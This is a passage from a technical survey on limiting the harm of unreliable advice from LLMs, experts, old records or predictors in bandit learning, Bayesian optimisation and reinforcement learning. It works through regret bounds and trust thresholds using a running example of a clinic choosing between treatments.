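### Limiting how much the advice can count

A system can also use advice on every round but limit its weight. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, do this for Bayesian optimisation. Before the search begins, an LLM, a human expert or both describe where good settings are likely to be. A fixed program turns the description into a score π(x) between 0 and 1 for every setting x, and a level of trust between 0.1 and 0.9. The system then multiplies the learner's usual score for each setting by

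M(x) = 1 − trust × (1 − π(x))

and tries the setting with the highest product. M(x) is never below 0.1, so the advice can make a setting less attractive but can't rule it out.

The main theorem concerns expected improvement, a rule that scores a setting by how much it is likely to beat the best result so far. The measure of loss is simple regret, the gap between the best result found so far and the best possible one. Because the multiplier lies between 0.1 and 1, the chosen setting has at least a tenth of the highest expected improvement available. Giroux and colleagues combine this with a classical analysis of expected improvement. Their bound on simple regret is the classical bound multiplied by

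1 / (1 − trust × (1 − π(best setting)))

If the advice gives the best setting a score of zero, the factor is 10 when trust is 0.9 and 2 when trust is 0.5. If the advice gives the best setting a score of 1, the factor is 1, however wrong the advice is about everything else.

Making up for a factor of 10 in regret can take far more than ten times as many trials. With d adjustable settings, the classical bound shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d) after n trials, apart from logarithms. At that rate, making up for the factor takes ten times as many trials with one setting and a million times as many with six. Actual runs may do much better than these bounds.

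### The same advice under a different algorithm

The theorem assumes noiseless results. Giroux and colleagues use a two-option example to show that the same multiplier can fail badly when the learner uses UCB and results are noisy.

Suppose the two options are the clinic's treatments, and the advice gives B a score of 0 and A a score of 1, with trust 0.9. The system multiplies B's upper end by 0.1 and leaves A's unchanged. After one patient on each treatment, B's upper end is 5.0, which the multiplier reduces to 0.5. A's upper end falls towards A's true rate of 0.5 as patients accumulate, but is still 0.54 after nearly 10,000 patients. B therefore never gets a second patient, and the clinic loses just under 2,000 recoveries.

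The learner's intervals widen slowly as the horizon grows, so the system does return to B, but the number of returns grows only about as fast as log T. Regret therefore still grows in proportion to T, as it does whenever the multiplier pushes the best action's true mean below another action's. With trust of 0.5, B's rate of 0.7 counts as 0.35, and the clinic loses about 1,975 recoveries. With trust of 0.2, B's rate counts as 0.56, so the system eventually settles on B and the clinic loses about 380.

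Even the choice of scale can change which option the system settles on. If the clinic added one point to every patient's result, the means would be 1.5 for A and 1.7 for B. Trust of 0.2 would reduce B's mean to 1.36, which is below A's, so the system would settle on A.

Expected improvement avoids this trap because, without noise, a setting that the system has already tried has an expected improvement of zero. The system must therefore eventually choose any other setting with a positive score, even if that score is multiplied by 0.1. Under UCB, by contrast, A's score never falls below 0.5.

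The measure of loss also matters. In the clinic's run, simple regret falls to zero once the first patient receives B, because the system has then tried the best treatment. That may be enough for an engineer who wants one good design from a search, provided the results are clear enough to show which design is best. But the clinic can't tell from one patient that B is better, and nearly everyone else has received A. A guarantee therefore applies only to the measure of loss and the algorithm in its proof.

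### Letting the advice fade

Giroux and colleagues prove that UCB recovers from a bad advisor if trust on round t is at most c/t for some constant c. The misplaced trust then adds regret that grows only with log T. With c = 0.9, the added term is about 64 lost recoveries for the clinic, but the theorem also multiplies the learner's own regret bound by up to ten. Their system keeps trust fixed by default because they designed it for searches of 8 to 30 trials that users judge by the best result.

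An earlier method uses fading from the start. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, multiply the learner's score on trial n by

π(x)^(β/n)

where β expresses the user's confidence in the advice. As n grows, the exponent approaches zero and the multiplier approaches 1 for every setting, provided π(x) is never exactly zero. For expected improvement, Hvarfner and colleagues prove convergence at the regular rate whatever the advice.

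Suppose β is 10 and the advice gives the best setting a score of 0.01. The multiplier is 0.01 on trial 10, 0.40 on trial 50 and 0.63 on trial 100. Hvarfner and colleagues note that people tuning neural networks often have fewer than 50 full training runs, so bad advice could affect an entire search of that size. The schedule also doesn't depend on the results, so good advice fades as quickly as bad advice.

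Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, use a fading average called HL-MBO. Experts look at pairs of possible experiments and say which is more promising, and a model learns their preferences. The system averages this model's prediction with the learner's. On round t the experts' share of the average is

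σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_E² + γt²σ_L²)

where σ_L and σ_E are the uncertainties of the learner's and the experts' models. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues set γ to 0.1. If the two models are equally uncertain, the experts' share is 48% on the first round, 8% on the tenth and 0.1% on the hundredth. If the experts' model is wrong but reports no uncertainty, its share starts at 91%.

The experts' share goes to zero as t grows, which is what Luna Gutierrez and colleagues mean by no-harm. But their fusion experiments allow about ten laser shots in a day. With equal uncertainties, the share averages 24% over those ten shots, so its eventual decline to zero offers little protection within the run.

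HL-MBO takes the idea from CoExBO, an earlier system with a convergence guarantee for a Gaussian process and UCB. HL-MBO replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network and UCB with expected improvement, so that guarantee does not carry over automatically. The HL-MBO paper shows that the averaged prediction approaches the learner's, but it does not bound the regret incurred in the meantime.

In one test, HL-MBO was deliberately given preferences collected from the worst part of the search space. Its performance dropped, but it still beat CoExBO and matched a method without human input on most tasks. A direct test of no-harm would compare HL-MBO with its own learner running alone.

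### Keeping advice out of the estimates

Advice can do lasting damage if the learner treats it as data. If the clinic's learner started with 1,000 imaginary failures for B, it would need many real patients to correct the estimate. *Structure, Not Belief* (Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala, 2026) avoids this by using an LLM only to change how the learner explores.

Their learner uses Thompson sampling. On each round it draws a random plausible value for every action, based on the results so far, and carries out the actions with the highest draws. In one of their problems, the system picks five news articles out of 200. They ask an LLM once to sort the articles into groups, and the system then correlates the random draws for similar articles. The learner updates its estimates only from real clicks, so the same results produce the same estimates however the LLM grouped the articles.

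This protects the estimates but does not prevent higher regret, because a bad grouping can still lead the learner to choose the wrong actions while it explores. When Kakaria and colleagues grouped the best actions with the worst and ranked those groups first, regret was 16.5% higher than with ordinary Thompson sampling.

Kakaria and colleagues then added a gate that checks at intervals how many of the actions with the best results are in the LLM's top group. Each time there is no overlap, the weight on the grouping falls by 30%, so less than 3% remains after ten such checks. With this gate, the bad groups raised regret by only 1.8%. They prove that the method returns to ordinary sampling if the disagreement persists, but they do not claim a bound on regret.

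Some of the benefit also had little to do with the LLM. On synthetic problems with 2,500 rounds, grouping the actions at random cut regret by 13.8%, and grouping them by their true quality cut it by 13.9%. Making the random draws 40% less variable, without grouping, cut it by 27.1%. Grouping links the random draws, which reduces exploration in a similar way and helps in short runs. By 25,000 rounds the gain from grouping was about 3%.

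LLINBO-Constrained, another of Chang and colleagues' gates, adds imagined results to the model, but only for one round at a time. The learner draws several possible results for the LLM's suggestion from its own predictions and keeps those that beat its highest predicted mean. It adds each one to a separate copy of the data, uses the copies to choose the next trial, and then discards them. If no draw beats that mean, the learner chooses the next trial as usual.

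The LLM chooses where to imagine a result but not its value, so the imagined values stay within a known distance of the learner's predictions. Chang and colleagues use this to prove the same growth rate as for the learner alone, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires intervals more than twice as wide as usual, so the system explores more.

### Staying close to a known treatment

All of these methods compare the system with its learner, which also makes many mistakes on early patients. A clinic may prefer to compare both with the treatment it already uses. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) requires the system to keep at least a fraction 1 − α of the expected reward of such a baseline at every round.

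Conservative UCB keeps a budget. Each round on the baseline adds αμ₀ to it, and rounds on other actions can reduce it. Before carrying out the learner's proposal, the system checks whether the budget would stay positive even if every non-baseline action were only as good as the lower end of its confidence interval. If not, it uses the baseline.

Suppose A is the clinic's standard treatment, with a known success rate of 50%, B is a new treatment, and α is 0.1. Each patient on A adds 0.05 to the budget. At first B's lower end is zero, so each patient on B could use up 0.45 of the budget, and the clinic must treat nine patients with A for every one with B. B's lower end rises above zero after about 38 patients. After about 450 patients total, 374 of them on A, the check never blocks B again.

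The clinic loses 75 recoveries in this way. An unconstrained UCB learner that knew A's rate would have lost none, because B's upper end always stays above 0.5. With α = 0.01, about 4,530 patients receive A and the loss rises to 907. For K alternative actions, Wu and colleagues prove that the constraint adds regret of at most about

K log T / (αμ₀)

to the learner's usual bound, and that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of roughly this size. The penalty is smaller when the baseline is nearly as good as the best action.

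A simpler method builds up the whole budget first and then runs the learner without checks. The budget has to cover the learner's worst-case loss, which is about 1,700 recoveries for one untested treatment. Each patient on A adds 0.05 recoveries to the budget, so the clinic would need to treat more than 30,000 patients with A before it could try B.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures how much the constraint increases regret in tests where the learner compares two items each round. One constrained learner always kept at least 99.1% of the baseline's value and had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained version. Using only the baseline led to 3.5 times the constrained learner's regret. Another constrained learner had 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained version, but the unconstrained version started 14% below the baseline and stayed below the permitted level for about 190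 rounds.

Conservative UCB's budget check also works on an advisor's recommendations, because it doesn't depend on who made the proposal. Suppose B is now the known standard, α is 0.1 and the advisor always recommends A. If the check is the only safeguard, about 2,440 of the 10,000 patients receive A and the clinic loses 488 recoveries. The loss grows in proportion to T, because each patient who receives B adds to the budget and so allows more bad advice to be followed. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of fixed-share guarantees.

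*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version of the constraint. Every action must reach the required share, so good results from earlier actions can't make up for a poor experiment. The clinic could then never give A when B is the standard. It could try a new treatment only if what it knew about similar treatments already showed that the new one was good enough.

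*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards received instead of their expected values, and assumes that the baseline always gives the same known reward. A clinic's standard treatment doesn't fit this assumption, because some patients recover on it and others don't. If the first patient given it failed to recover, the clinic would already have broken the constraint.

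### A fixed allowance instead of a share

The system could instead guarantee that its total loss relative to the baseline will stay nearly constant, however long it runs. If the baseline always takes the same action, this guarantee rules out good learning, because the system could try worse-looking alternatives only a few times in total, too few to recognise one that is slightly better. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) therefore assumes a baseline that gives every action some probability. If the clinic's standard practice is to give A to 90% of patients and B to 10% at random, the clinic learns about B without departing from that practice.

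Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, use such a baseline in an algorithm called DUET. It first chooses the learner or the baseline with equal probability. When the results show that the baseline has fallen far enough behind the best fixed action, DUET doubles the learner's share. When the learner has fallen too far behind, DUET restarts with a smaller share for the learner and a larger allowance for its mistakes.

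Expected loss relative to the baseline grows only with log T, while regret relative to the best fixed action grows roughly with √T. For the clinic, log T is about 9, apart from constants, but a 10% allowance on the mixed baseline would be 520 recoveries. DUET's guarantee is an average over possible runs, so an unlucky run can lose more, whereas Wu and colleagues' constraint holds at every round with high probability.

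Such a guarantee is harder to provide when results are delayed, because a bad treatment can reach many patients before the first failures appear. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) therefore requires stronger evidence against the baseline before the learner's share increases. The extra evidence required grows with √D, where D is the sum of all the delays, measured in rounds. Loss relative to the baseline still grows only with log D, but the bound on regret relative to the best action now grows with √T + √D. If every outcome in the clinic arrives 30 patients late, D is 300,000 and √D is about 548, more than five times √T.

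## What does robustness cost, and how should the threshold be set?

A gate that limits the harm from a bad advisor also limits the help from a good one. Several results show that no gate can avoid this tradeoff entirely, and they also help with choosing the threshold.

### Old records of unknown quality

The limit is easiest to see when old data replaces the advice. Suppose the clinic has records from another hospital, where A cured 65% of patients and B cured 70%. The clinic could skip most of its exploration if its own cure rates are the same, but otherwise the records may favour the wrong treatment.

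Cheung and Lyu (2024) proved in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that unless a policy has a limit on how far the records may be off, it cannot have both a better regret bound than UCB when the records match the true rates and one no worse than UCB's when they don't.

The proof compares two worlds with identical records. In the matching world, the records are right. In the shifted world, A cures 75% of this clinic's patients. B cures 70% in both worlds, so the clinic can tell the worlds apart only by giving patients A.

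With 100,000 patients, UCB typically loses about 270 recoveries in either world. A policy that relies on the records might give A to only 25 patients on average in the matching world, and lose about one recovery. But 25 results are too few to distinguish a 65% cure rate from a 75% one reliably. In the shifted world, by a standard inequality from information theory, this policy has at least a 26% chance of giving B to half the patients or more, which loses at least 2,500 recoveries. Its average loss there is therefore at least 650, more than twice UCB's.

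In the general proof, the treatments differ by T^(−β) in the matching world, with β between 0 and ½, and UCB's regret there is of order T^β log T. Any policy that improves on this by a factor of T^ε has regret of order T^(1−β) in some shifted world, which grows faster than √T. This holds even if the clinic knows the other hospital's rates exactly, so more records would not help. The result concerns only how fast regret grows, so a learner with narrower intervals could still beat UCB by a constant factor in both worlds.

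*Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for trials that stop once the best treatment has been identified with a set confidence. Such a trial has to give the right answer in both worlds, so it needs enough new patients to distinguish the two worlds, whatever the records contain.

### What a limit on the bias is worth

Cheung and Lyu's own algorithm, MIN-UCB, requires a valid bias bound V for each treatment. This is a number at least as large as the gap between the treatment's recorded rate and its true rate at the clinic. For a treatment with n local patients and m old records, MIN-UCB calculates the usual upper end from local results and a second one from the pooled data:

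pooled average + √(2 log(2t/δ) / (n + m)) + V × m/(n + m)

Here t is the current round and δ is the permitted chance of error. The last term allows for the largest bias that V permits. Both upper bounds are valid, so the algorithm uses the smaller one.

Suppose the original clinic, where A cures 50% of patients and B cures 70%, has accurate records of 1,000 patients on A. With V = 0.05 and the interval formula used so far, the upper end of A's pooled interval starts at 0.5 + 0.136 + 0.05 = 0.686. This is below B's true rate, so the learner has almost no reason to try A and avoids nearly all of its usual loss of 62 recoveries. With V = 0.2, the records don't reduce the loss, because the clinic's own results rule out A just as soon.

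Up to constants, the number of patients on A that the records save is

m × (1 − ω/g)²

where g is the difference between the treatments and ω is V plus the recorded rate minus the true rate. The saving is zero when ω is at least g. With V = 0.05, the 1,000 records are worth about 560 local patients. Records that understate A's rate are worth even more, because they steer the learner away from the worse treatment.

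The bound V has to be true. If A actually cures 75% of this clinic's patients and the clinic sets V = 0.05, A's upper end stays at about 0.686 and the learner abandons the better treatment, losing about 500 recoveries over 10,000 patients. Cheung and Lyu point out that their impossibility result also rules out tuning V from the run's own data, so V has to come from another source, such as how much treatment results have varied between other hospitals.

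### From records to advice

An advisor that names B for every patient is like a set of records with unknown bias. It gives the same advice in both worlds, so it cannot help the clinic tell the two worlds apart. Like V, the advice error η is an outside limit on how misleading the source can be.

Unlike old averages, advice can also contain new information about each patient. Wei, Luo and Agarwal (2020), in *Taking a hint*, studied contextual bandits in which a predictor forecasts the result of every action before each choice. They measured the predictor's total error E by squaring its largest error in each round and adding up the squares. They proved that if an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than √T with every perfect predictor, it must grow faster than √T with some imperfect one. So the impossibility also holds for advice that changes from case to case.

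Ignoring constants, the best possible regret is √E × T^(1/4) when the algorithm knows E. When it doesn't, they achieve √E × T^(1/3). Over 10,000 rounds with E = 16, these bounds are 40 and about 86, compared with 100 for a learner that ignores the predictor. If the predictor is useless, the bound for unknown E rises to about 2,150.

Without contexts, regret of order √E is possible even when E is unknown. This bound does not help the clinic, because E depends on individual patients' results. As Cheung and Lyu note, even a predictor that knows the true rates has a large E. For a treatment that works half the time, a forecast of 0.5 misses every patient's result by 0.5, so E is at least 2,500 over 10,000 patients and grows in proportion to T.

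There is an exception when the system can make small changes to the advised action. In *Leveraging Initial Hints for Free in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Cutkosky, Dann and colleagues (2022) studied actions that can be any point in a d-dimensional ball, with rewards that are a linear function of the point. Their algorithm tries points very close to the advised one, which sacrifices little reward but shows whether moving in another direction would increase it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is of order √T when the advice is good and d√T, the usual worst case, when it is bad. A clinic could vary a dose in this way, but it couldn't use the method to choose between two drugs, because there are no small steps from one to the other.

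### How much protection against one error costs in the other

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, worked out the trade-off for separate actions. Suppose the advisor always names A and the fallback learner has settled on B. The system's regret against B is the most it can lose, over all possible success rates, compared with giving everyone B. Its regret against A is defined in the same way. Up to constants, Lattimore proved that

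(regret against A) × (regret against B) ≥ T

A rough argument shows why. Suppose the system must keep its regret against B near 10. If A is worse than B by g, each patient given A adds g to the regret, so the system can give A to only about 10/g patients. If A is better by g, the system must give it to about 1/g² patients to detect the difference. At g = 0.1 both numbers are 100, so the system cannot reliably detect a difference much smaller than that. If A is better by slightly less than 0.1, the system may miss this for the whole run and lose nearly 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 recoveries.

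| Regret against the fallback's choice | Rough regret against the advisor's choice | Minimum from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 100 | 100 | 12.5 |

The table is for 10,000 rounds. Lattimore proves that the product is at least T/8 for normally distributed results with variance 1. Yes-or-no outcomes follow the same pattern with a different constant. Lattimore's matching algorithm is only guaranteed to stay within 252 times its targets, so the middle column gives an order of magnitude.

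Robustness adds regret because the clinic sees only the result of the treatment it chooses. If it could see what both treatments would have done for each patient, it could keep its regret against one treatment constant while barely increasing its regret against the other. *Causal Bandits* (2024) finds a similar trade-off between regret in problems with a helpful causal structure and regret in general.

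Lattimore's algorithm subtracts a handicap from each action's upper end, equal to the regret allowed against that action divided by T. Allowing a regret of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds gives a handicap of 0.1. The tolerance ψ in LLINBO-Justify is likewise a handicap on whatever the advisor did not recommend. A constant ψ of 0.1 therefore allows a possible loss on the order of 1,000 recoveries, and a ψ of 0.01 allows one on the order of 100. The clinic lost only 175 at ψ = 0.1 because its treatments differ by 0.2. If they had differed by 0.1, it would have lost 500.

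In a simulation with ten actions and 5,000 rounds, Lattimore's algorithm did better than an unbiased version when the best action was one of the two it favoured most, and worse when the best action was one of the other eight.

### When the clinic knows the advice error

Cao and colleagues proved a lower limit for every policy that can consult an advisor with error η. In the worst case, its regret is at least of the order of

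min(ηT, the bandit's own regret)

The bandit's own regret here is the lowest that any learner without an advisor can guarantee. For two treatments and 10,000 patients, this regret is about √(2T) = 141, ignoring constants. With η = 0.001 the minimum is 10, and with η = 0.01 it is 100. Above about η = 0.014, the advisor no longer improves the worst case. Over a million patients that cutoff falls to 0.0014, so the same advisor can be worth following in a short run but not in a long one. The clinic's learner loses only 62 because a difference of 0.2 is much easier to detect than the differences in the worst case.

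A system that knows how good the advice is can get close to this limit by deciding once, at the start, whether to follow it. Cutkosky and colleagues' switching rule follows the advised action throughout if that action's total expected loss is no more than the learner's regret bound, and otherwise ignores the advice.

The advisor's average error is more useful than η for this choice. The advisor that is wrong for 3% of patients has the same η as one that is always wrong, but it loses only 60 recoveries in total, about as many as the learner loses.

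### Why partial trust may gain nothing

*Timely Information Updating for Mobile Devices Without and With ML Advice* (Hsu and Tseng, 2025) identifies a problem in which the best policy almost always follows the advice completely or ignores it. A phone must decide when to send its latest status to a nearby access point. Waiting makes the information stale, while sending uses an amount of energy that varies by up to a factor of R. A machine-learning system suggests when to send, and a setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how closely the phone follows the suggestions. Smaller values mean the phone relies on them more.

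When sending is expensive relative to waiting, the algorithm's cost is at most λe^(λ/R)/(e^(λ/R) − 1) times the cost of following the advice (consistency) and at most e^(λ/R)/(e^(λ/R) − 1) times the lowest possible cost (robustness). Hsu and Tseng prove that this trade-off is optimal.

| R | λ | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
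| 10 | 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.05 | 100.5 |

At R = 10, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 barely improves consistency but makes the worst case almost ten times as bad. Hsu and Tseng therefore recommend following the advice completely if its cost is guaranteed to be at most R times the lowest possible cost, and ignoring it otherwise. Partial trust does help at R = 1, so this is not a general rule. They also assume that an adversary controls the costs and the length of the run, and their algorithm does not learn from results whether the advice is good.

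In the clinic, trusting the advisor for a while only postpones the losses. Suppose that for the first 1,000 patients, the clinic follows the advisor that is wrong 3% of the time. It loses 6 recoveries among them, compared with 31 under the learner. But only 30 of these patients receive A, and UCB needs about 310 patients on A, so the learner gives A to another 280 later and the total loss is again 62. Trusting the advisor first may still be worthwhile if the run could end early, or if the advisor is better than the learner for a group of patients that the system can identify.

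### Choosing Δ

In the clinic, the best threshold therefore depends mainly on whether the advisor would lose less than the learner over the whole run. The table shows the recoveries lost over 10,000 patients for different values of Δ, using the repaired LIBRA gate with its second check. The first three advisors all have η = 0.2.

| Δ | Always wrong | Wrong for 30% | Wrong for 3% | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
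| 0.05 (far below η) | 2,000 | 600 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.1 (below η) | 1,470 | 600 | 62 | 62 |
| 0.2 (equal to η) | 368 | 158 | 62 | 62 |
| 0.5 (far above η) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

At Δ = 0.05 the intervals never become narrow enough for the learner to take over, so the system always follows the advisor. At Δ = 0.5 the advice affects only the timing of the losses. At the values in between, the system loses more than the learner alone would if the advisor is bad, and saves nothing overall if the advisor is good.

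If the clinic follows Cao and colleagues' advice to set Δ at or somewhat above η, it will trust the advisor for too long. The gate compares Δ with the width of an interval, and that width greatly overstates the learner's likely error. After 1,000 patients under UCB alone, B's interval is still 0.30 wide, although the learner has lost only 0.03 recoveries per patient. If the clinic can't rule out a bad advisor, it should set Δ at several times η. A very small Δ makes sense only with strong outside evidence that the advisor is good enough to follow throughout.

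### When nobody knows η

The clinic can get that evidence from a pilot in which the advisor answers cases whose right answer is already known. Over 10,000 patients, following the advisor beats using the learner if the advisor is wrong for fewer than 3.1% of them. If the advisor makes no mistakes on 96 representative cases, the clinic can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3.1%. Over 100,000 patients, the limit falls to about 0.5%, and the pilot needs about 600 cases without a mistake.

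A small pilot is also likely to reject good advisors. An advisor with a true error rate of 1% would make at least one mistake in 96 cases more than 60% of the time. The clinic could allow a few mistakes, but would then need more cases. A pilot makes sense only when the right treatment varies between patients. If B were better for everyone, the clinic would learn that from one known answer and wouldn't need the advisor.

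Testing the advisor on live patients is much less efficient, because recovery is a noisy sign of whether the treatment was right. An advisor that is wrong for 3.1% of patients lowers the recovery rate by only 0.006. Detecting that difference would take more than 200,000 patients from each source, by the earlier formula for a single planned check.

Another option is to start with a generous tolerance and reduce it over time. With Justify and a tolerance of c/√t on patient t, the losses over 10,000 patients are:

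| Tolerance | Advisor always wrong | Advisor always right |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | 67 | 57 |
| 4/√t | 89 | 46 |

The learner alone loses 62 recoveries, so the larger tolerance risks losing 27 more for a chance to save 16. This option needs no estimate of η and limits the losses, but it gives up most of the benefit of a perfect advisor. In LIBRA, the threshold would have to rise instead, because a higher Δ means less trust in the advisor.

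The clinic could also run several thresholds side by side and shift towards the one with the best results. With CORRAL, described earlier, four thresholds would add a term of about √(4T) = 200 recoveries to the regret bound over 10,000 patients, more than three times the learner's usual loss. Over a million patients, the term would be 2,000 recoveries, or 0.002 per patient. This approach is therefore better suited to long runs with many actions, where the learner alone would lose much more.

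ARROW-CB, an earlier algorithm that Cheung and Lyu discuss, applies the same idea to old records. It tries several weights for the records, from ignoring them to using them fully, and needs no bound on their bias. For an ordinary bandit problem, its regret bound is at least of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). That is about 585 for the clinic, compared with 141 for a learner that ignores the records.

Choosing among several advisors also adds regret. In the contextual problem that Wei and colleagues studied, regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of predictors. With about √T predictors over T rounds, such as 100 predictors over 10,000 rounds, searching for the best one can cancel the whole benefit of having them, even if one is perfect.

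## What changes when actions alter later states or cannot be undone?

So far, the treatment one patient received has had no effect on later patients. In many other problems, an action changes the situation the system faces next. An antibiotic can make a patient's next infection harder to treat, and each step a robot takes determines where its next step starts. In such problems, a bad advisor can do harm that continues after the system stops following it, and some of that harm may be permanent.

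The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the system is in some state, such as a patient's current condition, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of an action, written Q\*, is the expected total reward from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn good policies from experience.

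Suppose the clinic now sees each patient ten times. On the first visit it can prescribe a mild antibiotic, which works for 70% of patients, or a strong one, which works for 75%. The strong drug leaves resistant bacteria behind, which lowers the success rate on each of the nine later visits from 70% to 50%. A bandit learner that scores each visit only by that visit's result would learn to choose the strong drug, although the drug adds 0.05 expected successes per patient on the first visit and loses 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 on the later ones. An advisor that recommends the strong drug would have an advice error of zero on the first visit under the definition used so far.

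### Why bandit guarantees do not carry over

In an MDP, advice affects which states the system visits and therefore what data the learner gets. Suppose the advisor makes the decision on every first visit and always prescribes the strong drug, while the learner handles later visits. After 2,000 patients, the learner has learned to treat resistant infections but has no data on ordinary ones at later visits. If the gate then drops the advisor and the learner prescribes the mild drug on first visits, ordinary infections will appear at later visits, and the learner's intervals for them will be as wide as on the first day. As in the bandit case, a proof about the learner alone doesn't cover this.

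The learner can also regain control in a state it cannot handle. For example, an advisor might put a patient on a high dose of a drug that has to be withdrawn slowly. A learner that has never prescribed this drug has no data on how to reduce the dose, and may stop the drug at once. Rejecting the next piece of advice could then harm the patient, even if starting the drug was a mistake.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* handles this with the intervention-stability condition, which appeared earlier in its bandit form. For an MDP, the loss on each step is

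gap = (value of the best action in this state) − (value of the action taken)

where both values include everything that follows. A standard identity shows that regret equals the expected sum of these gaps over the states that the combined system actually visits. Intervention stability requires the gaps on the learner's own steps to add up to at most some bound B(T). The regret bound then has the same form as in the bandit case:

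regret ≤ B(T) + (ε for each piece of certified advice followed) + δTH

where H is the number of steps per patient and δ is the chance that any interval misses the true value.

The paper proves a bound B(T) for an optimistic learner, the MDP counterpart of UCB. Every combination of state, step and action has its own interval, whose width after n visits is at most CH√(ι/n), where C is a constant and ι a logarithm. As before, the widths shrink whatever the advisor does, and their sum is at most

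2CH√(HSATι)

for S states and A actions. This grows with √T, but it starts out very large. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, and with C and ι both set to 1, the bound exceeds the total reward available until T reaches about 80,000.

The paper also measured the learner's losses in a simple chain of states, with 20 runs for each version:

| Learner | Advice | Learner's total loss | Growth exponent | Final return |
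|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | No | 883 | 0.724 | 72.2 |
| Optimistic | Yes | 942 | 0.975 | 72.5 |
| Posterior sampling | No | 554 | 0.474 | 73.4 |
| Posterior sampling | Yes | 493 | 0.691 | 82.8 |

The growth exponent is the slope of loss against time on log-log axes. At an exponent of 0.724, doubling the length of the run multiplies the loss by 1.65. At 0.975, it multiplies the loss by 1.97, which is almost linear growth. The proven inequality held in all 20 runs of the optimistic learner with advice, but only because the interval widths added up to about 2,200, far more than the measured loss. If both trends continued for ten times as long, the loss would be about 4,700 without advice and 8,900 with it. The √T bound means that near-linear growth cannot last forever, but it can last throughout a run of practical length.

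Advice did not lower the final return in this test. The posterior-sampling learner, which works like Thompson sampling but draws a plausible version of the whole MDP, lost less with advice, although its exponent also rose. The test is therefore evidence that a learner can lose its usual rate of improvement when an advisor shares control, but not that advice made the system worse. The paper does not prove stability for posterior sampling.

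Another test in the same paper shows why designers accept this risk. In each state of a "combination lock", one secret action out of four moves the system forward and the others send it back to the start. The chance of guessing seven correct actions in a row is one in 16,384. With a simulated advisor that knew the code, the gate averaged 0.12 queries per episode and closed 47% of the gap between no advice and perfect advice. The execution certificate contributed nothing in this test, because it blocked all advice at tolerances up to 0.9 and none at 1, the largest possible value.

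### Advice that comes with value estimates

An advisor that only names an action gives the system little to check. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) studies an advisor that predicts Q\* for every state, action and step before the system starts.

In the bandit version, the system keeps a confidence interval for each action. If the prediction lies inside the interval, the system uses it. Otherwise, the system uses the nearer end of the interval. It then picks the action with the highest number. A prediction that is too high gets corrected because the system tries the action and the interval then lowers the number, but a prediction that is too low for the best action may never be corrected because the system has no reason to try it.

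Golowich and Moitra therefore require the prediction for the best action in each state to be at least as high as its true value, a condition they call distillation. In their example, one action is worth 1 and all the others are worth 1 − Δ. An advisor that predicts 1 − Δ for every action is wrong only about the best one, but its advice is useless. If the only wrong prediction is instead for an inferior action, regret falls from the order of A/Δ to about 1/Δ.

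The system runs ordinary UCB for the first λT rounds to guard against predictions that fail this condition. Suppose the original clinic receives a correct prediction of 0.5 for treatment A and an incorrect prediction of 0.4 for B, whose true success rate is 0.7. Without exploration, every patient receives A and the clinic loses 2,000 recoveries. With λ = 0.06, UCB gives B to about 480 of the first 600 patients, just enough to lift the lower end of B's interval above 0.5. Every later patient receives B, and the clinic loses about 24 recoveries in total. With λ = 0.05, the lower end only reaches 0.48, so every later patient receives A and the clinic loses about 1,920.

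The right λ therefore depends on the difference between the treatments, which the clinic doesn't know. If A worked 60% of the time and the advisor predicted this correctly, even λ = 0.06 would be too small, and the clinic would lose about 960 recoveries.

MDPs are harder because the value of each action depends on the values of later states, so errors in the predictions can compound from step to step. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm, QLearningPreds, refines the predictions as results arrive, eliminates actions that it has shown to be inferior, and ends the exploration phase separately for each state. Apart from logarithms, its regret is at most

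√(TSAH¹⁰/λ) with any predictions

√(λTSAH¹⁰) + √(FTH⁵) if the predictions satisfy the distillation condition

where F is the number of combinations of state, action and step for which the predictions are misleadingly high. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 makes the bound for bad predictions ten times as large and cuts the first term for good ones to a tenth. A second version of the algorithm lets the user choose the worst-case regret directly, as long as it is not set too low, which avoids having to guess λ.

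With ten steps per patient, √H¹⁰ is 100,000, so these formulas describe how regret grows but cannot predict its size in a real clinic. The system also starts again after every patient, so a mistake with one patient cannot affect the next patient.

In *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) study a single long run with no restarts. They assume a baseline policy whose cost is proven to be at most some multiple of the lowest possible cost. Their algorithm, PROP, moves the advisor's action towards the baseline's until the two are within a permitted distance.

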